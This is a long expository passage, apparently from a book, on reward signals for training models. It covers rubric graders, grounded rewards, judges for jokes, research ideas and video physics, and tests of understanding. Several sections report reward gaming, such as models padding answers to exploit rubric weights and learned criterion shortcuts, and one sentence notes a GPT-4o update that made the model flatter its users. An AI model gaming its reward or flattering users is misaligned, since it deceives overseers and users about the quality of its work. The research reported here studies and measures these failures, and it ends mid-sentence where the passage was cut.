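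Researchers trained a model on medical and scientific questions, once with a cheap grader and once with a better one. They then compared both graders with a stricter panel of three leading models that was not used in training. The better grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, while the cheap one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the model had just started getting credit for and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the cheap grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or mistook a related topic for the required point.

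Better grading did not solve the second problem. The panel compared answers to medical questions from the untrained model and the model trained with the better grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10), less concise (−2.91) and worse overall (−1.02). In science, the panel still preferred the trained model in only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

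A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten facts and one point for making no false statements. An answer that adds two of the facts and one falsehood gains one point overall. Further falsehoods don't lower the score, because the answer has already lost the point for accuracy. The easiest way to raise the score is then to write longer answers with more claims.

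Mahmoud and colleagues have not tested this explanation by changing the weights. Their overall verdicts also come from models, not doctors or patients. The panel agrees with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but people may not share its overall preference for the untrained model's answers. Still, the same three judges reversed their preference without the rubric, so the rubric did not capture the qualities that otherwise affected their verdicts.

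For developers who can't afford a panel, the researchers suggest a cheaper warning sign. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software compares how probable those answers are for the model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In training with the cheap grader, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving, while the cheap grader's scores kept rising to the end.

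### Hiding part of the rubric

If a criterion counts at every training step, the model can learn a shortcut to satisfying it. For example, a tidy bulleted summary can count as "well organised" for every question, whatever it contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random part of each rubric at every step, usually 30% or 50%. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly.

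Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make random removal less effective. If three criteria test for almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which worked better.

The models were trained on one set of questions and tested on another, with a stronger grader that took no part in training. For the largest model, removing half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on difficult medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions.

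Hiding half the criteria slows the decline in scores but doesn't stop it. On the research questions, the ordinary model fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of training, and the model with half its criteria hidden fell 16.4. Stopping training in time would have helped more, since the ordinary model's best score was 67.5%, well above what either model averaged later. But a developer needs a stronger grader to know when to stop, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much as the grader used for training.

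Hiding criteria also can't add one that the rubric lacks. The stronger grader in this study also used rubrics, so the experiment does not show whether answers improved in ways that no rubric mentioned. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding criteria for specific faults, changing the weights, or updating the rubric as the model changes.

### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton would base the reward on the real outcomes of a model's actions. In their view, ratings and comparisons are flawed because a person judges an action before seeing its consequences. A model trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, a limit they call an "impenetrable ceiling". Similarly, they argue that a model trained to reason from human thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it.

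In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from measurements of strength. People can provide grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tastes good is describing a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is prejudging the cake. On this view, an audience's laughter is a grounded reward for a comedy script, and a comedian's opinion of the script is a prejudgement.

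One signal is rarely enough, so Silver and Sutton suggest a separate neural network that picks and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would occasionally report how satisfied she was and the network would adjust, so a small amount of human judgement could direct a great deal of learning.

The strongest evidence for replacing ratings comes from games and formal mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. But games are very easy to repeat, and their rules define success exactly.

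Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that physicists raised this difficulty at a panel with Silver in September 2025. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, where an operator controls the magnets that keep the protons on course. A program could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but one bad trial would melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer added that even harmless physical experiments take time and money. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid large ones.

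A real outcome can also be a poor measure of the goal. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes, sales and profit. The thumbs-up votes used in the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users were also real reactions from people who had received the answers. Liang and colleagues' results with shopping assistants suggest that timing matters too. Silver and Sutton propose using user feedback to correct a badly chosen signal, but this works only if users notice what has gone wrong.

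### Tasks a model can practise

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that checkable results are not enough, because a model must also be able to attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. He calls such tasks "grindable". His main example was using ordinary websites. It is easy to check whether a program has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, but at the time models were improving at such tasks much more slowly than at programming.

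Patel's explanation is that a thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but an online shop would block them if they all practised on its site. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour. He grants that there are other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, so his example is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

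Many valuable skills are harder to train on real outcomes than online shopping is. Someone who starts a company, fights a court case or runs for office may wait months or years for a result, and can't then go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered. Patel argues that people can learn from a few such experiences, but models need far more examples when they learn through changes to their parameters.

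Patel describes the leading AI companies as betting that this won't matter. In their view, a model trained on millions of checkable tasks of thousands of kinds should learn general habits, such as trying another approach after a failure or working towards a distant goal. It could then learn an unfamiliar job from the information it encounters on the job, with no further training. Patel considers it an open question whether this will work.

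The Riemann proof does little to settle whether practice on testable tasks helps with open-ended ones. Lean checks proofs consistently and at low cost, so formal mathematics is as easy to practise as any task could be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Even if Yudkowsky is right, that excludes jokes and perhaps businesses. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, practice at searching did not improve performance in mathematics, but 200 training problems are a very small test of the transfer that AI companies are betting on.

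Patel expects models to learn instead from the work people give them. After a week on a project, a model has much useful information in its working text. Developers could store these lessons permanently by training the original model to match the experienced version's predictions. More speculatively, a model could build a simulation of the job and practise in it. In his sketch, the user decides whether to keep a week's lessons by giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That would bring back the immediate human verdict, which flattery can sway.

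### Choosing a signal

Someone teaching a model can first ask how well software could check the result, how easily the model could try again, and how long the result takes to arrive.

| Task | Automatic check | Repeated attempts | Wait for the result | Signal to start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Complete | Almost free | Seconds to hours | Proof checker |
| Order from a website | Complete | Only on a copy of the site | Minutes | Automatic check on the copy |
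| Medical advice | Partial | Cheap to write, risky to try out | Days to years | Experts' rubric, with comparisons of overall quality |
| Joke | None | Cheap to write, but audiences tire | Seconds | Reactions of the intended audience |
| Language course | Partial, by exam | One per learner | Months | Short quizzes and teachers' comparisons |
| New company | Profit, eventually | Almost none | Years | Worked cases and experts' comparisons |

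Slow results are often too scarce to train on. Suppose a new lesson plan raises exam marks by one point on average over the old one, while marks vary between pupils with a standard deviation of 10. About 800 pupils would have to follow each plan for the difference to be two standard errors above zero. The robot Hopper needed about 900 comparisons to learn a backflip. At 1,600 pupils per comparison, 900 comparisons between lesson plans would take about 1.4 million exam results. A few thousand results could still show whether the quizzes used for training predict exam marks, or whether other training measures predict profits or a research idea's later citations.

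Most real tasks need more than one signal. Software can check the quotations in an essay and a rubric can cover what the assignment requires, while readers compare the essays as a whole. If the developer adds these scores together, training will favour whichever is easiest to raise. She can instead require accurate quotations, so that an essay with an invented one scores zero however well it does elsewhere. This works only where the check is reliable, because a faulty check would reject good essays too.

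The developer should keep at least one signal out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues noticed their model's answers getting worse only because they also asked for a verdict without the rubric. The developer can do the same by collecting a few hundred comparisons from people who have never seen her criteria, and repeating this as training goes on. If they start to prefer an earlier version of the model while the training score is still rising, she should go back to that version and find out what her criteria left out.

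## Three worked cases of jokes, research ideas and physical motion

Researchers have trained models to judge cartoon captions, research ideas and the physics of generated videos. Developers usually also want models that write funnier captions, propose better research, or make videos in which objects move realistically. A good judge could help train such models, but only some of the experiments tested whether it does.

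### Captions for cartoons

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. One cartoon showed people with absurdly large mugs, and the winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" To get the joke, a reader has to notice the size of the mugs and realise that a drink that big might need a whole cow's worth of milk.

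*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) builds three tests from 704 of these cartoons. In the matching test, a model sees five captions and picks the one that belongs to the cartoon. In the ranking test, it picks the better of two captions for the same cartoon, only one of which was a finalist or a crowd favourite. In the explanation test, it explains a joke, and people compare its explanation with a researcher's.

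The best model by 2023, GPT-4, worked from written descriptions of the cartoons and matched 84.5% of captions correctly, compared with 94% for people. People preferred human-written explanations to GPT-4's more than two-thirds of the time.

The ranking test was a weaker measure of understanding. People picked the editors' finalist only 64.6% of the time, and a model that saw the two captions without the cartoon did about as well (64.5%). Finalists apparently have recognisable wording, so a model can do fairly well on this test without understanding the joke.

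Readers can also rate captions online as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Hessel and colleagues had more than 114 million of these ratings from about 250 contests, enough to rank thousands of captions for each cartoon. In 2024 another group released a large dataset of such rankings, which researchers could use to train models on a particular audience's taste.

### Learning the crowd's taste

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the rankings to train GPT-4o. Each question contained a description of a cartoon and two captions, one from the crowd's top ten and one ranked about 1,000th. The researchers first corrected the machine-written descriptions, nearly a quarter of which contained mistakes; one described two snakes as a snake and a turtle. They also had a reasoning model, o1-preview, explain why each caption was funny.

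With these explanations and careful prompting, GPT-4o chose the higher-ranked caption 67.3% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons. On 100 other cartoons, its accuracy rose to 82.4% with the explanations and 79.4% without them, so fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. Asking GPT-4o to judge as a particular kind of reader, such as a lawyer or a cartoonist, raised its accuracy by at most three points.

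Those 5,580 labels carry at most about 700 bytes of information, so they probably taught GPT-4o which differences between captions this audience cares about, not how to detect them.

A model can evidently explain why a joke is funny without being able to predict how funny people will find it. A humour expert approved more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations, yet adding them to the prompt raised accuracy from 73% to only 76% in one comparison. The gain may have been small partly because the researchers told o1-preview that every caption was a winner, so it wrote favourable explanations for the weak captions too.

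Five well-known caption contest experts took a similar test. They averaged 78%, and the best, the contest's creator Bob Mankoff, reached 85.3%. The fine-tuned model did better than the average expert but not Mankoff. These margins are uncertain because each expert judged only 50 of the easier pairs.

The model did much worse when the captions were closer in quality. When choosing between a caption ranked in the 30s and one ranked in the low 300s, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the average expert and 68% for the best. By the formula used earlier for human raters, a judge that is right 82.4% of the time provides about 0.33 bits per comparison, and one that is right 63.2% of the time provides 0.05. A model learning to write captions needs a judge that can make these finer distinctions, because once its jokes are competent, they will be closer in quality.

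### Teaching how a joke works

A common theory of humour holds that a joke presents a mismatch, or incongruity, and then resolves it in a surprising way. In one cartoon, a giant amoeba sits on an aeroplane. The winning caption, out of five, was "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." It resolves the mismatch by treating the amoeba as an inconsiderate passenger.

In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages to reason about cartoons and choose their captions. They first trained the models on guides, discussions and editorial analyses about writing captions. They then fine-tuned the models on worked analyses that described the scene, found the mismatch and identified the caption that resolved it. Another model wrote these analyses from a template based on expert practice, and people checked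 them. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the models for choosing the right caption in the right format. When the choice was right, a model also gave extra reward for reasoning that used the cartoon's important details and discussed the joke in a good style.

The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved from 56% to 69% on matching and from 56% to 76% on the ranking test of Hessel and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 was better at matching (83%) but worse at ranking (63%). Training made almost no difference on the closest pairs from Zhou and colleagues, where the model stayed near chance at 51%.

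Vural and colleagues also tried the stages separately on their smallest model.

| Training | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| Texts about captions | 41.0% | 51.7% |
| Worked analyses | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| All three | 59.7% | 64.4% |

The paper describes the worked analyses as the main source of improvement, but in these figures reinforcement learning alone produced a larger gain. Training on texts about captions made the model slightly worse at judging captions. This fits the worry that a model can learn to discuss jokes without getting better at recognising good ones. However, all three stages together gave the best ranking result, so the texts and analyses may help once a model is also rewarded for choosing correctly.

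A model trained on editors' choices may learn a different sense of humour from one trained on crowd votes. A professional caption writer identified every finalist in this study but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the easier pairs and 40% of the closest ones. Vural and colleagues suggest that professionals value originality and craft, while a crowd prefers jokes that more people will get. The five experts in the earlier study agreed with the crowd more often, so one professional is weak evidence that professionals and crowds generally differ.

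Neither study trained a model to write captions. Zhou and colleagues propose using their ranking model to pick the best of many candidates, and Vural and colleagues include some plausible examples from their models. They also mention HOMER, a 2026 system that uses a theory of verbal humour to guide existing models and gets better captions than ordinary prompting. HOMER's results suggest that knowing how jokes work can help a model write them, but they are not evidence about whether using a better judge to train a model would improve its captions.

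### A judge trained on citations

Citations are a public record of which work researchers found useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used this record to train a judge, then used the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas that could have long-term impact.

The researchers made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints dated up to 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model was given both titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing and predicted which paper had more citations. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct predictions. Citation counts determined which predictions were correct, so the researchers did not have to ask anyone for an opinion.

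The tests presented each pair to the judge twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. The table gives the results for a judge with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
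| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Scores from conference reviewers | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without any special training, so a strong general model can predict citations about as well as the smaller trained model. The training mainly brought a much smaller model up to that level. The trained model also improved in physics after training on computer science, which suggests that some signs of a highly cited paper are common to several fields.

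### From a judge to a generator

To train the generator, Tong and colleagues gave it one of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 each time and asked for a follow-up idea. One of these papers examined whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks can enable a model to do things its base model could not. As a follow-up, the trained generator proposed a bonus for attempts that depart from the base model's usual paths but still look promising.

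The generator wrote several ideas for each paper, and the judge compared every idea with every other. With $G$ ideas, the reward for idea $i$ was its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} s(i,j)$$

Here $s(i,j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. Eight ideas would need 28 comparisons. If every comparison has a winner, the average reward in a group is always one half, whether the ideas are all excellent or all poor.

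Three other language models then compared the generator's ideas from before and after training. By majority vote, they chose the trained generator's ideas for 81.5% of 200 new papers. The generator's average win rate against three leading models rose from 30% to 54%.

Tong and colleagues also trained a copy of the generator using the judge as it was before it learned from citations. This copy beat the untrained generator 73.0% of the time. On papers from later in 2025, the gap was wider. The generator trained with the citation-trained judge won 83.0% of the time, and the copy trained with the earlier judge won 70.5%. The first gap is about two standard errors and the second about three. The better judge led to higher-scoring ideas, though most of the improvement over 50% came without any citation training.

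But nobody carried out the ideas, and language models decided which were better. These models may favor the same features as the judge, such as a confident abstract on a popular topic. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' overall verdicts on ideas did not always predict the quality of the finished research.

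### Merit and fashion

A paper's citation count depends on how popular its topic is and how well known its authors are, as well as on its merit. A modest paper on a crowded topic can get more citations than an important paper on a neglected one. Pairing papers by field and date removes only part of this effect.

Tong and colleagues therefore ran two stricter tests, one pairing papers linked to the same computer scientist and the other pairing papers on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge had learned more than which names and broad subjects are popular. But it could have learned which methods and phrases are in fashion within a subject.

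The other results fit both explanations. The judge's agreement with reviewers is some evidence that it recognizes merit, because reviewers score a paper before most of its citations arrive, but reviewers can follow fashions too. The judge was also good at predicting online attention, which is closer to popularity than to scientific value. Its success on papers from 2025 shows only that what it had learned did not go out of date within a year.

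Papers that researchers ignored at first and later found important would be a better test. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that early citation counts miss such papers. Someone could train a judge on citations from each paper's first two years, then test whether it also picks out the papers that people still cite after twenty years. That test still would not show whether the judge can identify sound work, because its input is only titles and abstracts.

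Fashion is a bigger problem for the generator than for the judge. A judge that has learned what is currently fashionable can still predict citations accurately, but a generator rewarded by that judge will propose more of what is already popular. If many researchers follow its suggestions, their citations will make those suggestions look correct.

### One researcher's taste

A developer could train a model on one researcher's judgements to avoid teaching it the crowd's fashions. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, had three language models rate the same ideas, and then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores.

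When two ideas had different ratings, the reward model trained on the first researcher's scores put them in that researcher's order 76.6% of the time. The one trained on the second researcher's scores did almost as well (74.7%), so the two people had similar tastes. The reward models trained on language models' scores were worse at predicting people. For the second researcher, they were right 62%, 53% and 46% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their somewhat different input may explain part of the gap, but it is still a reason for caution about Tong and colleagues' results, where only language models judged the ideas.

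Gu and colleagues next trained a small generator for each rater. Software rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that persuasive wording would not raise the score. Another model subtracted points for faults such as repeating earlier work or proposing a study nobody could carry out.

The two researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 pairs. If they had no real preference, a combined split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. They did not compare the ideas with those of a generator trained without their ratings, so the result can't show that learning their taste helped.

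One of the language models did make that comparison, and it preferred the full system to a version without the taste score in 51 of 76 pairs and to a version without the deductions for faults in 69 of 76. Scoring ideas on this rater's taste helped, but deducting for faults helped more. Without the deductions, the generator probably found ideas that scored well on taste but were poor in other ways, as the work on overoptimisation would predict.

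The taste score was also less useful for choosing ideas than for training. In another test, the researchers used the score to pick one of eight ideas from the untrained generator. The trained generator beat these selected ideas in 60 of 76 pairs, exactly as often as it beat unselected ideas. The reward model had learned from ideas by five language models, and those ideas may differ in obvious ways, while eight ideas from one small model are probably much more alike.

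Fan and colleagues tried to learn a researcher's taste from far less data. Seven quantum researchers each made 15 comparisons between research proposals. The system began with a general model of what makes a proposal good, trained on AI judgements that took into account how past research had turned out. It then adjusted this model to each researcher.

On new pairs, the general model scored 0.680 and the personal versions averaged 0.693, where 1 is perfect. The test had 70 pairs, so the difference is about one pair. Fifteen comparisons carry at most 15 bits of information, so a model can learn little from them about what is distinctive about a person. Some researchers did make opposite choices on the same pairs, so there were real differences to learn.

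The system did not learn to write proposals, but in a separate trial it helped 20 researchers find them by ranking the proposals they explored. When its ranking disagreed with that of a language model that had simply seen the researcher's history, the researchers engaged more with the system's choice in 68% of non-tied cases.

### Videos that look right

Whether a video obeys physics is less a matter of taste. A dropped glass should fall, and water should not vanish as someone pours it. But training a video model on viewers' preferences can make its videos less physically accurate.

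*Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes how this happens. A developer usually asks viewers to compare two clips that the model generated from different random noise. One clip may show a quick throw and the other a slow movement. Fast motion is more likely to come out with a smeared hand or a bent ball, so viewers tend to choose the slow clip without visible flaws. From many such choices, the model learns to make things move less.

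DenseDPO, a partial remedy, adds noise to a real video and has the model restore it twice. Both clips then contain the same motion and differ only in details, and viewers compare them segment by segment. This removes speed as a reason for choosing a clip, but viewers still have to notice the physical mistakes.

Software can also measure some physics directly. NewtonRewards, one method in the survey, estimates velocity from how the image shifts between frames and rewards motion that fits Newton's laws. Beautiful scenery doesn't raise the score, but this kind of check covers only laws that someone has written down and can measure.

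### Asking about one law at a time

Viewers may judge physics better if a developer asks about it specifically. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 prompts that each state what should happen. For example, a prompt says that a ball reaches the edge of a table and falls off, rather than just that it rolls across the table. Eight models made a video for each prompt, starting from a given first frame.

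The researchers recruited 459 people, trained them briefly and asked them to score each video from 1 to 5 on general qualities and on two to four of 13 physical laws. The laws covered solid objects, fluids and light. After removing careless or inconsistent raters, they kept the scores of 352 people.

No model did well. Google's Veo 3.1 and the open model Wan2.2 tied for the best overall score, 3.28, and the worst was 2.56. Only the separate scores showed that Veo was much better at fluids (3.65 against 3.18) and Wan slightly better at solid objects. On average across all eight models, scores were lowest for solid objects and highest for light.

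When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves ranked the models in nearly the same order. But two individual raters agreed on which of two videos was better only 73% of the time, excluding ties, which is about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed on chatbot answers. Averaging many ratings therefore gives a reliable ranking of models, but a single comparison is noisy even when the question is about physics.

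Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a judge on the human scores. On videos from a model it had not trained on, its average scores differed from people's by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weak evidence that the judge could train a video model, because a judge that gave every video the average human score would have no error on this measure and still could not tell a good video from a bad one. Lin and colleagues built the judge for measurement and did not train a video model on it.

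Human scores are also an imperfect standard for questions of fact. One video showed a teapot turning in front of a mirror. People gave the reflection 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini gave it 1, with the explanation that the reflected spout pointed the wrong way. Lin and colleagues count this as Gemini's mistake. But a benchmark built on human ratings would also penalize a model for detecting a real fault that the raters missed.

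Small faults matter most in robotics. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an automated judge on more than 12,000 answers from four people with robotics experience, who answered seven yes-or-no questions about videos of robot arms. Early in training, the judge tended to miss brief violations, so the researchers gave those examples more weight. According to this judge, all 13 models tested were weakest on contact and on support and motion. A typical fault is an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty space, which a viewer could easily miss if the rest of the video looks realistic.

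### Surprise as a score

A model can also learn how things move by predicting what happens next in real videos. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It predicts a compressed summary of the missing part rather than every pixel, which encourages it to follow objects and their motion and ignore details such as carpet texture.

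The researchers turned this ability into a score. V-JEPA 2 sees a few frames of a generated video and predicts the summary of the frames that follow, $\hat z_k$. It then sees those frames and computes their actual summary, $z_k$. The surprise is the average mismatch over all positions $k$ in the video:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\bigl(1-\cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\bigr)$$

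where $\mathcal K$ is the set of positions. The cosine is 1 when the two summaries point in the same direction, so a perfectly predicted video has a surprise of zero. If a ball stops in mid-air, V-JEPA 2 predicts that it will go on falling, and the surprise rises.

Yuan and colleagues generated 16 videos for each prompt and kept the least surprising one, without retraining the video models. In a stronger version, they also used the surprise score to steer each video while the model was generating it. They tested this on PhysicsIQ, which gives a model the start of a real filmed event and compares its continuation with what happened. The table gives PhysicsIQ scores, out of 100, for the video model MAGI-1.

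| How the researchers chose the video | PhysicsIQ score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 55.2 |
| Error in predicting pixels | 54.7 |
| Verdict of a general vision-language model | 54.4 |
| V-JEPA 2's surprise | 60.3 |
| V-JEPA 2's surprise, with steering | 62.0 |

Here, only selecting videos with V-JEPA 2 gave better results than taking a single video. On a harder version of the test, where generation starts from one image, selecting with V-JEPA 2 raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 42.3 to 46.4. Some other signals also helped there, but by less than two points each.

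People noticed the improvement only slightly. In four comparisons across two video models and two sets of prompts, they judged the selected and steered videos more physically plausible 53% to 59% of the time when they had a preference.

V-JEPA 2 computes surprise without the prompt, so surprise can't show whether a video matches what the user asked for. When MAGI-1 generated videos from text alone, the share that passed an automatic grader's physics check rose from 25% to 33%, but the share that passed its check for following the prompt fell from 54% to 45%. Human raters saw almost no change in how well the videos followed the prompt.

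A video in which nothing happens may be the least surprising, so heavy training on this score could produce the same slow motion that viewers' preferences do. The PhysicsIQ results are somewhat reassuring because a still video would match real movement badly. However, choosing among 16 videos optimizes the score less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

### Ratings or prediction

Yuan and colleagues did not compare learning from prediction with learning from ratings, so their results don't show that models learn physics better from prediction. The vision-language models they tested were small and general-purpose, answered a yes-or-no question about plausibility, and had not trained on viewers' ratings of physics. A fair test would have a judge like that of Lin and colleagues, a reward model trained on ordinary preferences, and V-JEPA 2 each choose one of the same 16 videos. Researchers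 could then use real footage and human raters to determine which choice was best.

There is still good reason to expect prediction to do well on physical motion. People know how a glass falls because they have seen things fall, so their ratings pass on, with some loss, what they learned by watching. A predictive model can learn directly from recorded video, which contains far more information than a few tens of thousands of ratings. It can also learn regularities that nobody could put into words.

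Prediction has limits even for physics. Yuan and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction poorly. It also learns what usually happens in videos, which isn't always what would happen in an unusual situation. Ratings are still useful for teaching a model what people want to see, such as a cartoon character who hangs in the air before he falls.

A model could learn to predict which jokes make an audience laugh, but laughter is itself a human judgement, whereas the motion of a falling glass can be checked without one. Research ideas fall between the two. An experiment can show whether an idea works, but whether it was worth trying depends partly on what researchers care about.

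### From judging to making

| | Captions | Research ideas | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Crowd's rankings | Citations | Prediction of real video |
| How well the judge did | 82% on unequal pairs, 63% on closer ones | 83% on pairs of papers | Raised scores more than any other signal tried |
| How researchers used it | To rank captions | To train a generator | To select and steer videos |
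| Effect on the output | Not tested | Models preferred the ideas 82% of the time | Closer to real footage, slightly more plausible to people |

In two of the three cases, a better judge led to better output by at least one measure. The evidence is strongest for motion, because the output can be compared with real footage, which neither the judge nor the raters control. For research ideas, the evidence of improvement comes from evaluations by other language models.

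A judge's accuracy can also be a poor guide to its usefulness in training. Researchers usually test a judge on pairs that differ clearly, such as a top caption and the thousandth, or a famous paper and an obscure one. During training, the judge compares several attempts by the same model, which are often similar. The fine-tuned GPT-4o lost most of its advantage over chance on more closely matched captions, and using Gu and colleagues' taste score to choose among eight ideas from one model brought no improvement.

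Before training on a judge, a developer should therefore have the intended audience compare a few hundred pairs of her own model's outputs and check how often the judge agrees with their choices. If the judge does little better than chance, training will mostly reward its mistakes. If it does well, she can follow Tong and colleagues and train one copy of the model with the new judge and another with the earlier version, but she should ask people which copy's work is better.

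## Testing whether the model has understood

After training, a developer has to find out whether the model learned the skill or only something that earns a good score. Teachers usually test this in pupils with a short exam, which works because a person who can state a rule and use it in a few cases can usually use it in others. This may not be true of a model, so a tester has to check each ability that a teacher would infer from the exam.

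### A procedure for the tester

Suppose a developer has taught a model to write deadpan jokes. Explaining, applying and transferring a skill each need their own test.

1. **Explanation.** Ask the model why a joke works. Then show it several explanations, some with one subtle mistake, and ask which are correct.
2. **Use.** Ask the model to pick the deadpan jokes out of a mixed set, write new ones on given subjects, and repair one with a missing line.
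3. **Transfer.** Have comedians write jokes in a form they have just invented, so that the model can't have seen it in training, and repeat the first two tests with those.
4. **Rewording.** Change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, and check that the model's verdict stays the same. Then change one that should matter, such as the word that carries the joke, and check that the verdict changes.
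5. **Comparison.** Give the same cases to the base model and to people.

The first test includes subtle mistakes because a model can recite a standard explanation without understanding it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models detected when a definition put a term in the wrong context. When the context was right, they judged definitions unreliably and rejected some correct ones.

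Reworded tests should include cases where the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same.

If the base model does as well as the trained one, training added little. A fair comparison presents each case to the base model as an unfinished document with a few examples. Testing people on the same cases shows whether a failure is peculiar to the model or the case is hard.

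The tester should record results for each type of joke, because the overall pass rate for each test doesn't show how many types the model passes all three tests for. Suppose a model passes the explanation test for 90% of types, the use test for 80% and the transfer test for 70%. It may pass all three for 70% of types, or for as few as 40% if it fails each test on different types.

She also needs enough cases. If raters accept 70 of 100 jokes from the trained model and 60 of 100 from the base model, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. With 400 jokes from each, the same percentages would be three standard errors apart.

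### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use concepts they explain correctly. In the opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that consisted only of facades.

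They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose her. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $\mathcal F_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions $S$ is what the researchers call a keystone if

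$$f \in \mathcal F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

and no smaller set would do. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood. But a model may hold an interpretation outside $\mathcal F_h$, and then its correct answers guarantee nothing about other cases.

To see how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Each model then had to classify, write and edit examples for the concepts it had defined correctly. The literary examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended.

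The failure rate counts only concepts that the model defined correctly. If $a$ is the share of questions it then gets right and $c$ is the share it would get right by guessing, the rate is

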